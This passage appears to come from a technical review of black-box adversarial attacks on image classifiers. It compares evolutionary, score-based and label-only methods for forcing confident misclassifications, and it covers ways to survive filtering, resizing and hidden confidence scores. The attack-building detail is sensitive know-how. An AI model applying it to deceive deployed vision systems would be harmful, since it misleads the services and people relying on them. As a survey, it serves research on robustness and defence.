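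Log-odds explain most of the pattern in the generation counts. If an ImageNet attack starts with the target class at a probability of one in a million, gets it into first place at 15% and stops at 75%, the log-odds go from −13.8 to −1.7 and then to 1.1. The first stretch is 12.1 units and the second is 2.8, so the second would take 19% of the generations if the log-odds rose at a steady rate. The measured share was 21%, or somewhat more after correcting for failed runs. The close match is partly luck, because the starting probability varies a lot between images, and a start at one in a thousand would raise the predicted share to 35%.

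The search also appears to speed up. In the CIFAR-10 comparison of the two algorithms, Chitic plotted the logarithm of the target probability against the generation number, and the curves were shallow for most of the run before turning steeply upwards. If the probability had grown by a constant factor each generation, the curves would have been straight lines. Chitic suggests that the algorithm spends most of its time finding the right regions or pixels to change. Another possibility is that the penalty on distance slows the early generations, when gains in probability are tiny. The stronger curvature that Dziedzic and Krishnan measured near adversarial images could also contribute.

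An attacker who mainly wants the target class to lead by a wide margin could stop earlier. A threshold of 0.75 guarantees that the target class leads the runner-up by at least 50 percentage points, but it also rejects an image with 60% for the target and 5% for the runner-up, where the lead is 55 points. Chitic proposes stopping based on the size of this lead instead, and mentions some first experiments without giving results.

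### Asking for 99.9%

Going from 95% to 99.9% would take about 11 more generations at the pace of the dog-to-horse run, but 99.9% proved much harder to reach on ImageNet. In *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022) set τ to 0.999 for the same ten pairs of classes and a nearly identical list of networks. They raised the limit to 103,000 generations, which they say such a high threshold required, and 716 of 1,000 runs succeeded. If the population was again 40, that limit allows about three million new images per attack.

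The likely obstacle is a perturbation budget that the earlier ImageNet settings don't mention. No colour value could change by more than 8 levels out of 255. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, this limits the L2 distance to 3,104, slightly less than the average of 3,132 for the images that had reached only 75% confidence. The search had to reach a much higher confidence with a smaller total perturbation, and it could no longer let useless changes accumulate. Nobody has run the same attack at 0.999 without the budget, so the separate effects of the higher confidence target and the budget are unknown.

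The same study ran a white-box attack, the basic iterative method, which repeatedly moves each pixel value a small step in the direction of the gradient. After five steps, the target class ranked first in all 1,000 images and had a probability of at least 99.9% in 549 of them. The evolutionary attack's higher count, 716, doesn't show that it is stronger, because it ran until it reached the threshold or the limit, while the gradient attack always stopped after five steps. A few more steps would probably have pushed many of the gradient attack's other images past 99.9%. Chitic and colleagues chose the threshold because so many of the gradient attack's images had already reached it, and they say that comparing performance was not their aim.

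The aim was to produce two sets of equally confident images to examine. In the 437 cases where both attacks succeeded, the evolutionary attack had added something close to white noise, while the gradient attack's changes were mostly smooth and gradual. Another network rarely assigned the target label to images from either attack. At least for targeted attacks with this budget, 99.9% confidence on one network therefore does not indicate what a different one will predict.

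### Whether the confidence survives processing

Extra confidence on the same network can still help an attack if something alters the image before the network classifies it. Chitic and colleagues passed their adversarial CIFAR-10 images, all with at least 95% confidence, through several common filters. After a sharpening filter, 95% of the images still got the target label. Fewer did after blurring or median filters, and sharpening followed by a median filter was the most effective defence.

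High confidence on the unfiltered image therefore did not guarantee that the attack would still work after filtering. Including the filter in the search worked better, by rewarding images that reached the target class both with and without it. This method succeeded in 88% of 4,500 attacks and took 1,250 to 2,404 generations on average, depending on the original class. Without a filter, 98% of attacks succeeded, and the averages ranged from 461 to 1,717 generations.

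Resizing is a more common kind of processing. Most ImageNet networks in these studies take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so larger photographs have to be shrunk first. An attacker could search for a full-size adversarial photograph directly, but a picture of 1,824 by 2,364 pixels has 86 times as many values to search over. When Chitic tried this, no image reached 55% confidence on any of the ten networks after 48 hours of computing. Attacking the small version and enlarging the result succeeded in 900 of 1,000 trials.

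Topal, Mancellari and colleagues (2024) refined this in *The Noise Blowing-Up Strategy Creates High Quality High Resolution Adversarial Images*. Their method enlarges only the perturbation and adds it to the original photograph, which preserves the fine detail. When the network shrinks the picture again, it removes part of the perturbation, which lowers the target class's probability.

A threshold of 0.55 gave the evolutionary attack's targeted images some protection against this loss, and 91.5% kept the target label after enlargement. The untargeted search stopped at the first wrong label. Its images had an average confidence of 35.9%, and only 9.9% still fooled the network. Besides producing higher confidence, the targeted search ran for longer and made larger changes. Other attacks in the study show that confidence isn't the only factor. Untargeted images from the fast gradient sign method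 averaged 52.2% confidence, yet 98.5% survived, probably because that method changes every pixel value by the full amount allowed. Targeted images from the basic iterative method averaged 90.1% confidence, and 88.6% survived.

Mancellari, Topal and Leprévost (2025), in *PoI+NBU*, tried to speed up the search by changing only the pixels that matter most to the original and target classes. They found these pixels with BagNet, a separate, freely available network, so the attack still needs only the target network's outputs. With the best settings, the attack took 67% fewer generations, but this figure comes from only two photographs.

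On the full set of 100 photographs, with MobileNet as the target and any change limited to 16 levels, 56 attacks reached 55% confidence. Topal and colleagues had managed 90 out of 100 on the same network when the attack could change the whole picture, though other settings may also have differed. Of the 56 images, 44 kept the target label after enlargement, and their average target probability fell from about 55% to 30%, a loss of about 1 in log-odds. If the target class had only just taken first place, at 20%, the same loss would reduce it to about 8%, and the original class could easily take the lead again.

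## Searching for confident errors within a fixed perturbation budget

The Luxembourg search sets the confidence in advance and lets the perturbation grow until the classifier reaches it. Most score-based attacks instead fix the maximum perturbation and push the classifier's output as far as they can within that limit. Left to run, such a search would approach the most confident error that the budget allows. But most of these attacks stop at the first wrong label, so they can have a high success rate and a low query count even when the wrong label barely outscores the correct one.

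### Changing a single pixel

Under the L0 norm, the smallest budget is one pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, let that pixel have any position and any colour, so each candidate is five numbers: two coordinates and three colour values. They search with differential evolution, which mutates candidates using the differences between existing ones.

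1. Draw 400 candidates with random positions and colours.
2. Make a child for each candidate from three randomly chosen members of the population, a, b and c. The child is a + F·(b − c), with F = 0.5.
3. Query the classifier about the child and compare it with the candidate at the same place in the list. The fitter of the two stays.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations.

If a, b and c lie in columns 10, 20 and 14, the child lies in column 13. The row and the colours follow the same rule. The steps are long while the candidates are scattered, because the differences between them are large, and they shrink without a schedule as the candidates gather around a sensitive spot. Each child competes with only one candidate, so a single good solution can't quickly spread through the population.

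On CIFAR-10, the fitness is the probability of the target class. On ImageNet, the search instead minimises the probability of the true class.

| Network | Pictures | Success | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | CIFAR-10 (Kaggle) | 68.7% | 79.4% |
| Network in network | CIFAR-10 (Kaggle) | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 (Kaggle) | 63.5% | 67.7% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 16.0% | 22.9% |

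On CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 68% and the average confidence was 74%. A picture counted as a success if at least one of nine targeted attacks worked, and each attack could use about 40,000 queries. A single targeted attack succeeded in only 16% to 23% of cases. The pictures came from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition site Kaggle, which includes blurred, rotated and clipped copies.

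On the original test set, with only correctly classified pictures, success fell to between 23% and 35% and mean confidence to between 54% and 60%. Su and colleagues had also changed the stopping rule. The search ran until the target class passed 90% probability on the Kaggle pictures, but stopped as soon as the target class overtook the true one on the original pictures. When two classes share nearly all the probability, that happens at about 50%, so the new rule could explain most of the drop in confidence. But the pictures and the trained networks had changed as well, so this comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

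Small pictures may not need an evolutionary search. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, point out that an attacker who allows only the extreme values of each colour channel can try every such colour at every pixel. That takes about 401,000 queries for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. For a CIFAR-10 picture it takes 8 × 1,024 = 8,192, fewer than the 12,400 to 20,000 that differential evolution needed on average to produce an adversarial image. The exhaustive search would also cover all nine targets at once, because each query returns all ten class probabilities, but it would miss pixels that work only with a moderate colour.

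### What an average confidence leaves out

The AlexNet result shows why a success rate should be reported with the confidence of the errors. If the successful images averaged 22.9% confidence, at most 46% of them can have reached 50%, which is at most 7% of all the pictures. Su and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the output after the attack as nearly uniform, because a uniform output over 1,000 classes would give each class 0.1%. As in the Pareto attacks, the confidence is low because the fitness function only rewards lowering the true class's probability.

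A confidence figure is just as misleading without the success rate. As a baseline, Su and colleagues changed random pixels to random colours. On the all convolutional network this fooled 49.7% of pictures with a mean confidence of 87.7%, compared with 68.7% and 79.4% for differential evolution. Judged by confidence alone, random search looks better. But the two averages cover different pictures, and random search succeeds mostly on the easy ones. If differential evolution did equally well on those, the other 19% of pictures that it fooled would have averaged about 58%. (The paper gives the random search 100 tries in one place and 80,000 in another, so the gap in success rates is hard to interpret. The effect on the averages is the same either way.)

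The success rate can also rise while mean confidence stays about the same. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the attack's success rate on the same network by 18 percentage points, to 86.5%, with a mean confidence of 79.2%. The share of all attacked pictures that reach a given τ would be more useful, but it cannot be calculated from a success rate and a mean confidence.

### Five pixels, and thin strokes

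In *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution* (2019), the same group, Su, Vargas and Sakurai, spread the change over five pixels. They minimised 0.25 times the true class's probability plus 0.75 times the colour change, and compared several values of F, the factor that scales the mutations. The colour change below is the average per pixel and channel, on the 0 to 255 scale.

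| Network | F | Success | Mean confidence | Colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | 0.1 | 71.9% | 90.3% | 20.4 |
| All convolutional network | 0.5 | 72.3% | 88.7% | 24.6 |
| Network in network | 0.1 | 72.3% | 83.6% | 14.3 |
| Network in network | 0.5 | 70.6% | 81.2% | 16.3 |
| VGG16 | 0.1 | 56.5% | 67.4% | 23.0 |
| VGG16 | 0.5 | 61.3% | 73.1% | 24.6 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 0.1 | 31.9% | 14.9% | 2.4 |
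| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 0.5 | 26.7% | 14.8% | 6.2 |

The paper's summary gives success rates of 61% to 72%, confidence of 73% to 89% and colour changes of 14 to 23 levels. For two of the three CIFAR-10 networks, these figures combine the success rate and confidence at F = 0.5 with the smaller colour change at F = 0.1, so no single setting produced all three.

On AlexNet, the five-pixel attack succeeded on twice the share of pictures that the one-pixel attack did, but the network's confidence in its errors was even lower. By the same reasoning as before, at most 10% of the pictures can have produced an error with 50% confidence, so the doubled success rate is poor evidence of more confident errors.

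These searches almost always used all 40,000 queries. They could stop early only if the weighted sum fell below 0.007, which would require a colour change of less than 2.4 levels even if the true class's probability were zero. The searches therefore had many queries left after the first misclassification to lower the true class's probability further. This may partly explain the high confidence on CIFAR-10, where the probability lost by the true class is split among fewer classes.

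*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger budget, 1% or 2% of the pixels, and spends it on thin coloured rectangles, or strokes. In untargeted attacks, these are 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. The search adds one stroke at a time, choosing the best of 25 random candidates. Once the strokes cover enough of the picture, it removes them one at a time, tries 25 replacements for each and accepts any that improve the score. At 1% coverage, this refinement raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6%.

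At 2%, the attack fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4% of ImageNet pictures with an average of 796 queries. On the same hardware and pictures, two earlier patch attacks, IMPACT and Patch-RS, reached 95.8% with 839 queries and 92.4% with 1,557. The attack took 0.22 seconds per picture, compared with 22.5 for IMPACT. It also caused two newer transformer networks, Swin-B and DeiT-B, to misclassify more than 98% of pictures, after an average of 780 and 592 queries respectively.

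However, the 2% is an average over the whole batch, including pictures on which the attack has already succeeded and stopped. If 80% of the pictures stopped at 0.5% coverage, the rest would have to reach 8% before the average reached 2%. The pictures that take longest to attack can therefore receive several times the stated coverage, unless the separate limit on the number of strokes prevents it. This averaging favours *STROKE* over attacks that cap each picture individually.

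### How each search uses the probabilities

Under an L2 or L∞ budget, the search can change every value in the image, so the problem is choosing which direction to move in. The main methods differ in how much information they use from the model's response to each query.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) presents SimBA, an attack that fits in under 20 lines of code. SimBA draws a direction q at random, without repeats, from a set of perpendicular unit vectors. It adds a step s·q to the image and keeps the step if the true class's probability falls. If not, it tries −s·q, and if that fails too, it drops the direction. In the simplest version, each direction changes one colour value of one pixel.

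Because the directions are perpendicular, the L2 length after T accepted steps is exactly s·√T. With the experiments' step size of s = 0.2, 100 accepted steps give a length of 2 and 400 give 4. This helps an attacker who wants higher confidence in the wrong label after the label has changed, because 25% more steps lengthen the perturbation by only 12%.

Guo and colleagues also tested a version called SimBA-DCT, which uses broad, low-frequency waves as directions. On a ResNet-50 network, either adding or subtracting the wave lowered the true class's probability for 98% of these directions, compared with 73% for single colour values. The waves made the search faster on most pictures but caused it to get stuck on a few.

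The Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al., 2020) also tries one change at a time, keeping it only if it improves the loss. It starts by adding vertical stripes of +ε or −ε, then raises or lowers the pixel values in random squares within the budget. The squares shrink as the search goes on. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper borrow this idea in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022). Their squares start at 10% of the image, or 71 pixels on a side for a 224 by 224 image. The area halves after 40 queries, again after 200, and so on until the side is about 4 pixels. Large squares and stripes work well because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns.

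Natural evolution strategies, or NES, use the size of the score as well as its direction. Ilyas and colleagues brought them to adversarial attacks in 2018. The search keeps one picture μ, adds N random noise patterns ξₙ to it and queries the results:

μ ← μ + (η / σN) · Σₙ f(μ + σξₙ) · ξₙ

Here f is the score to maximise, σ is the strength of the noise and η sets the step length. Suppose a sample includes a pattern ξ and its negative −ξ, with scores of −3.9 and −4.1. Their contributions add up to 0.2·ξ, a small move towards ξ, which scored higher. The average of these contributions over enough patterns points along the gradient. After each step the attacker brings the picture back inside the budget, for example by clipping every change to ±ε.

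CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) ranks the candidates and ignores how far apart their scores are. It draws them from a bell-shaped distribution around a mean m, then moves m to a weighted average of the best ones. It also learns the shape of the distribution. Leaving out some refinements, the update of its covariance matrix C is

C ← (1 − c)·C + c · Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢyᵢᵀ

where the yᵢ are the best candidates' steps away from the old mean, the wᵢ are their weights and c is a learning rate. The distribution stretches along directions that have recently worked, and a separate rule adjusts its overall width. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, C would have over 11 billion distinct entries. Attackers therefore evolve a coarse pattern, such as 32 by 32, and enlarge it, or keep only the diagonal of C.

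GenAttack is a genetic algorithm for targeted attacks. According to Lapid and colleagues, its fitness function rewards a higher probability for the target class and lower probabilities for the other classes, and, like POBA-GA, it picks parents in proportion to their fitness. Its mutation rate adapts so that it explores widely at first and makes finer changes later.

These differences affect the choice of score. Replacing a probability with its logarithm doesn't affect SimBA or CMA-ES, because the candidates stay in the same order, but it does affect NES, which multiplies the noise by the score. Roith and colleagues give NES the log-probability of the target class in targeted attacks and the logit margin in untargeted ones. Both scores avoid the flat part of the S-curve that made raw probabilities fail in Carlini and Wagner's experiments.

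### Consensus-based optimisation

Roith and colleagues tested a newer method, consensus-based optimisation. It keeps a population of candidates and computes their weighted average, called the consensus point. Candidate n has the weight exp(−βfₙ), where fₙ is its value of the loss to minimise and β sets how strongly the best candidates dominate the average. Every candidate then moves towards the consensus point and receives random noise proportional to its distance from that point, so the search narrows as the candidates converge.

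In a targeted attack, the loss is −log pₜ and the weight simplifies to pₜ^β. With β = 1, a candidate with a target-class probability of 2% gets twice the weight of one with 1%, regardless of how the other candidates score.

If the candidates jump all the way to the consensus point and scatter again with noise of a fixed strength, the method is called consensus hopping. The consensus point then moves by a weighted average of the noise patterns. This update matches the NES formula, except that its weights are exponential and add up to one. Roith and colleagues prove that for a smooth loss, with unlimited samples and suitably small noise, both methods follow the gradient, with errors that shrink faster than the step.

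The proof does not cover the 50 samples per step that a real attack uses, but the experiments are consistent with it. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, NES needed 1,823 queries on average, consensus hopping 1,833, and full consensus-based optimisation 494. So the exponential weights alone make little difference, and the reduction probably comes from keeping a population whose noise adapts to its spread. It may also help that the method re-evaluates only 10 of its 50 candidates at each step.

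### Three evolution strategies compared

Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, ran CMA-ES against NES and the (1+1) evolution strategy, which keeps one picture, adds random noise and retains the result if it is better. All three evolved patterns of 32 by 32 pixels, with a limit of 10,000 queries. These are the untargeted results on ResNet-50, with failed attacks counted at the limit:

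| ε (L∞) | (1+1) success | NES success | CMA-ES success | CMA-ES mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% | 3,219 |
| 0.03 | 48.6% | 71.0% | 99.6% | 701 |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% | 294 |
| 0.09 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% | 60 |

At ε = 0.09, all three algorithms needed a median of one or two queries, so random noise was usually enough and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Comparing them is informative only at small budgets or in targeted attacks. In the targeted test, CMA-ES succeeded on 77.1% of pictures, the (1+1) strategy on 6.2% and NES on 4.2%.

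The comparison puts NES at a disadvantage, though. Qiu and colleagues gave CMA-ES a population of 25 but ran NES with one sample per step, which makes its gradient estimate extremely noisy. With 50 samples, Roith and colleagues found that NES failed on only 0.8% of targeted attacks on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, with a median of 5,305 queries. About half of its attacks would therefore have succeeded well within the 10,000 queries that Qiu and colleagues allowed. CMA-ES may still be better, but by less than a factor of 18.

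The results also show how averaging over only successful attacks makes a weak method look better than it is. At ε = 0.05, successful runs took an average of 89 queries for (1+1) and 281 for CMA-ES. With failed runs included, the averages are 2,994 for (1+1) and 294 for CMA-ES.

### Two simple evolutionary attacks

*EvoBA* (Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu, 2021) is designed to change few pixels. In each generation, it picks a random pixel in a single parent image, makes 10 to 40 children with different random colours there, and keeps the child with the lowest true-class probability as the next parent. On CIFAR-10, it changed 17.7 colour values on average with 179 queries, while SimBA changed 99.5 with 207 on the same network. On ImageNet, EvoBA took 1,242 queries, compared with the 1,665 that Guo and colleagues report for SimBA, but its L2 perturbation was about 50% larger and it was tested on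 only 50 images.

QuEry Attack, by Lapid and colleagues, evolves a population of 70 images. It uses the Square Attack's stripes to create the starting population and its squares as mutations. The fitness is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, plus a penalty on L2 distance. With an L∞ budget of 6/255 on ImageNet, QuEry Attack needed a median of 276 queries on Inception-v3 and 211 on ResNet-50, compared with 263 and 248 for the Square Attack. These similar results suggest that the stripes and squares matter more than the evolutionary search.

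### Stopping at the first wrong label

QuEry Attack, EvoBA, SimBA and the three evolution strategies that Qiu and colleagues compared all stop as soon as the predicted label changes. If the search takes small steps, the final image lies only just across the decision boundary. Individual images shown by Roith and colleagues give an idea of the resulting confidence, though not of its average. A goose that InceptionV3 had recognised with 99.9% confidence became a "park bench" at 18.9%, and an Egyptian cat became a "Chesapeake Bay retriever" at 18.3%. A Square Attack example ended as a "centipede" at 74.8%, perhaps because a single large square can move the image well past the boundary.

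An attack can also produce high confidence without aiming for it. Guo and colleagues used SimBA on Google's cloud vision service only to push down the service's three top-ranked labels, and succeeded on about 70% of 50 pictures within 5,000 queries. In the one example they show in detail, the service labeled camera equipment "weapon" and "gun", both with 94% confidence.

To turn such a search into a τ attack, the search must continue until the wrong class reaches τ, and the score must reward that class. In a targeted attack, the score is usually already the target's probability or its logarithm, so only the stopping rule has to change. *STROKE* lets the user turn off early stopping, and its targeted search then keeps raising the target's probability until the queries run out. Gupta and colleagues describe their errors as high-confidence, but their main tables report success rates and query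 counts.

An untargeted attack also needs a new score. Suppose an ImageNet picture is now misclassified, with 15% for the leading wrong class, 5% for the true class and 80% spread over the rest. A score that rewards only lowering the true class's probability can free at most 5 more percentage points, which would bring the leading wrong class to just 20% even if it received all of them. The attacker can instead fix that wrong class as the target and maximise its log-probability, which takes probability away from all the other classes. EvoBA could do this even though it has access to only the top label and its probability, because that probability belongs to the wrong class once the label has changed.

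### What the extra confidence costs in queries

The number of extra queries depends on where the search starts. If an untargeted attack starts from a picture classified with 90% confidence, and nearly all the remaining probability belongs to one rival class, the rival's log-odds must rise by 2.2 to reach the decision boundary and by another 2.9 to reach 95%. If they rise at a steady rate, reaching 95% takes 2.3 times as many queries as reaching the boundary. In the previous section's targeted ImageNet example, the log-odds rose by 12.1 before the target class took first place, and reaching 95% from there would take another 4.7. At a steady rate, that would add only 39% to the query count. The Luxembourg group measured a comparable increase for 75% confidence, at least 36% when failures are counted.

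Two experiments with the one-pixel attack on AlexNet give a rough estimate of how many more queries an attack uses if it continues after the first misclassification. The original experiment searched until the probability of the true class fell below 5%, which took 25,600 queries on average. Roith and colleagues repeated the attack with a different implementation and counted queries only up to the first success, and their successful runs took 3,871. The success rates were nearly the same, at 16.0% and 15.4%. Continuing past the first misclassification may therefore have increased the query count more than sixfold, although differences in software and images could account for some of the increase. The longer search lowered the probability of the true class without requiring a high probability for any wrong class.

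A fixed budget also limits how much confidence an attack can reach. Once most pixel values have moved by ε in useful directions, further queries gain little, and some images will never reach τ. An attack that must reach τ within a fixed budget should therefore need more queries and fail more often.

### Which attacks need the fewest queries

Roith and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison. They ran NES and consensus-based optimisation themselves, along with a diagonal version of CMA-ES on CIFAR-10, and took the other figures from earlier papers. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack with an L∞ budget of 0.05. No failure rate exceeded 3.5%.

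| Task | NES | CMA-ES | Consensus-based | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,823 | 840 | 494 | – |
| ResNet-50, untargeted | 1,044 | 270 | 250 | 73 |
| Inception-v3, untargeted | 1,388 | 630 | 417 | 197 |
| Inception-v3, targeted | 10,164 | 6,662 | 14,478 | – |

For untargeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks, the Square Attack clearly needs the fewest queries. Most of its advantage seems to come from its random square perturbations. When Roith and colleagues used random squares as the noise in consensus-based optimisation, that method's average query count on ResNet-50 fell from 250 to 96.

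The low query count comes with a large L2 perturbation. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.05 gives an L2 norm of 19.4, about five times SimBA's average of 3.98. If the L2 norm has to stay near 3, SimBA-DCT is a better choice. It reached 97.8% success with 1,283 queries on ResNet-50 in Guo and colleagues' tests. Roith and colleagues list those two figures under Inception-v3 and could not reproduce them on that network, where they got 86.9% and 2,112 queries. The mix-up of networks probably explains the difference, since Guo and colleagues had already found Inception-v3 noticeably harder to attack.

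Adversarially trained models are harder to attack. On a robust MNIST classifier with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the Square Attack and consensus-based optimisation reduced accuracy only to 88.3% and 88.5%, respectively, even with a million queries per image. A standard white-box attack, which uses gradients, left accuracy at 89.6%, so for these models the small number of adversarial images within the budget is a greater obstacle than the lack of gradients.

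Targeted results are more relevant to an attacker who wants confidence, because raising one wrong class to τ is a targeted task once that class is fixed. The methods rank differently on targeted attacks. Consensus-based optimisation needs the fewest queries on CIFAR-10 but the most on Inception-v3, where CMA-ES leads and succeeded on every picture. *STROKE*'s success rate on ResNet-50 drops from 98.4% to 43.0% when it has to produce a particular class within 10,000 queries. A method that finds some wrong label in 73 queries may therefore not be the one that reaches 95% confidence in the fewest queries.

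## When the confidence score is hidden or altered

The score-based searches described so far read a probability after each query, so they can stop as soon as the wrong class reaches τ. An operator can prevent this by returning only the label or by returning altered scores. Attackers can still find misclassified images in both cases, but they have much less control over confidence.

### Why labels do not reveal confidence

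In the earlier linear example, doubling the softmax temperature cut an image's confidence from 95% to 81% without changing any label. Label queries therefore can't reveal the temperature, so a label-only attacker can't aim for 95% confidence. The attacker can push an image further past the decision boundary, which usually raises confidence, but can't tell by how much.

A system that hides its confidence scores still reveals information about them if it announces when it rejects an input. Suppose a system answers "cat" only at 95% confidence or more and otherwise answers "unsure". An attacker who counts "unsure" as a failure then searches along the 95% contour instead of the ordinary decision boundary. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced the Boundary Attack, describes the method as extremely flexible about what counts as adversarial, so the attacker would only have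 to change the test for success.

### Walking along the boundary

Unlike score-based attacks, most label-only attacks start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it towards the original. The Boundary Attack does this by trying small random steps, keeping each one that leaves the image misclassified, and adjusting the step size as it goes.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made the walk more efficient by estimating the direction of the gradient from labels alone. With the step-by-step account in *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, the untargeted version works roughly like this:

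1. Add random noise to the original until the label changes.
2. Find the boundary by binary search on the line between the noisy image and the original.
3. Query many slightly noisy copies of the boundary image. Average their noise patterns, counting a pattern as positive if the copy is misclassified and negative if it isn't. The average points roughly away from the correct class.
4. Take a step in that direction, then search for the boundary again on the line to the original.

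Labels are most informative at the boundary, where about half the noisy copies fall on each side. But the final image is also at the boundary, with its top two classes almost exactly tied. The binary search can halve its starting interval 26 times, narrowing it from 50 L2 units to less than a millionth of a unit. Rounding the pixel values to 256 levels moves a 224 by 224 colour picture by about 0.001 in any given direction, which is more than a thousand times the width of that final interval. Saving the image as an ordinary file would therefore have roughly an even chance of undoing the attack.

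The repeated binary searches also use many queries. *ADBA* (2024) avoids most of these searches by comparing two directions at the same distance from the original image. If the image is misclassified in one direction but not in the other, the first direction is better, and the attack doesn't need to find exactly where either boundary lies. The goal is still to find the smallest perturbation.

### Estimating a score by counting labels

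An attacker who wants something like a score can build one from labels. Ilyas and colleagues proposed this in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). The attacker adds random noise to N copies of an image x, queries them all, and counts how often the classifier returns the wrong class t:

ŝ(x) = (1/N) · Σₙ 1[label(x + ξₙ) = t]

Here ξₙ is the noise on copy n, and the bracket equals 1 if the label is t and 0 otherwise. If the service returns a ranked list of k labels without scores, each copy can instead contribute k minus the rank of t. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) also describes this version. The search can then treat ŝ as if it were a probability.

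If the true share is s, the standard error of the estimate is √(s(1 − s)/N). With 100 copies, the standard error is 5 percentage points at a share of 50% and 2.2 points at 95%. In the panda example, a score-based attacker could see the probability of "cat" rise from 24.5% to 24.9% with one query per picture. A label-only attacker would need about 93,000 copies of each picture to detect the same difference between two shares at two standard errors. Using the same noise patterns on both pictures would reduce that number, but it would still be large.

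The estimate is least useful when the true share is near 0% or 100%. If none of 100 copies gets the label t, the true share could still be as high as 3%. A search that starts where the true share is one in a million would get only zeros, so Ilyas and colleagues start from an image of the target class. If all 100 copies get the label, the true share could be anywhere above 97%.

More copies would reduce the sampling error, but the share would still measure stability under noise, not the model's confidence. In the linear example, an image with 95% confidence lies 0.37 units past the boundary. If the noise has standard deviation σ for each pixel value, only its component perpendicular to the boundary affects the label, and the share of copies that keep the wrong label is Φ(0.37/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That share is 84% for σ = 0.37 and 64% for σ = 1, although the model's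 confidence in the image is 95% in both cases. Changing the temperature alters the confidence but not the share.

### POBA-GA without scores

Chen and colleagues tested this substitute in their genetic algorithm, POBA-GA. They estimated the probabilities from 100 noisy copies of each image and attacked VGG19:

| What the model returns | Success | Queries to first success |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 98% | 536 |
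| Labels only | 73% | 6,276 |

They write that the number of queries rises "about 100 times" because each estimate takes 100 queries, but their figures show an increase of about 12 times. (Their main comparison also gives 96% for the version with scores, not 98%.) At 100 queries per estimate, 6,276 queries cover only 63 images, barely more than one generation of 50, while the version with scores took about 11 generations. The label-only attack probably succeeded mainly on pictures where the starting noise already fooled the classifier or nearly did, while harder pictures failed and were left out of the average.

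The noise was also rather weak for estimating confidence. If the printed value of 30 is a variance on the 0 to 255 scale, as the notation suggests, the standard deviation is 5.5 levels, or 0.021 on the 0 to 1 scale. In the linear example, 99% of the noisy copies would then keep the wrong label once the model's real confidence reached 60%. The estimate hardly changes above that point, so the search could barely distinguish an image with 60% confidence from one with 95%. Chen and colleagues don't report the real confidence of the label-only version's images.

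### Evolution strategies that use only labels

*EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) combines the Boundary Attack with the diagonal version of CMA-ES. It minimizes the L2 norm of the perturbation, plus a penalty of 1,000 if the classifier still gives the correct label. The objective has no confidence term because the attack receives only labels from the classifier.

In each generation, EvolBA samples candidates around an image on the boundary. Misclassified candidates pull the search in their direction, with more weight on those closer to the original, and correctly classified ones push it away. After a step in the combined direction, a binary search brings the image back to the boundary. These are the average L2 perturbations on 50 ImageNet pictures:

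| Classifier | EvolBA, 2,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 2,000 queries | EvolBA, 30,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 30,000 queries | Boundary Attack, 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 20.3 | 16.1 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 19.2 | 3.52 | 3.07 | 4.28 |
| Inception-v3 | 21.5 | 50.3 | 1.85 | 31.48 | 2.05 |
| Vision transformer | 29.0 | 21.4 | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.65 |

On models other than Inception-v3, where HopSkipJump seems to have got stuck on many pictures, HopSkipJump does better after 2,000 queries and the two attacks are close after 30,000. Tajima and Ono also tried starting from the original picture with its fine detail replaced by that of a fractal. On Inception-v3, this cut the perturbation after 2,000 queries from 21.5 to as little as 12.2, but the advantage had almost disappeared by 30,000.

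All these attacks use far more queries than a score-based search needs for a similar result. In tests by Guo and colleagues, SimBA-DCT reached an L2 norm of about 3 on ResNet-50 with an average of 1,283 queries. HopSkipJump needed about 30,000, roughly 23 times as many, but the two tests used different images and software, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

In the 2026 workshop paper *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos tried to make CMA-ES use queries more efficiently. Their attack, DACES, starts at the original picture and keeps widening its random samples until one is misclassified. It evolves a coarse pattern, such as 16 by 16, usually with 23 candidates per generation. At first it queries only the candidate closest to the original and treats the others as misclassified too. Once that candidate is classified correctly, the attack queries about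 six, and it queries all 23 only when most of those six are also classified correctly. This allows 80% more generations for the same number of queries.

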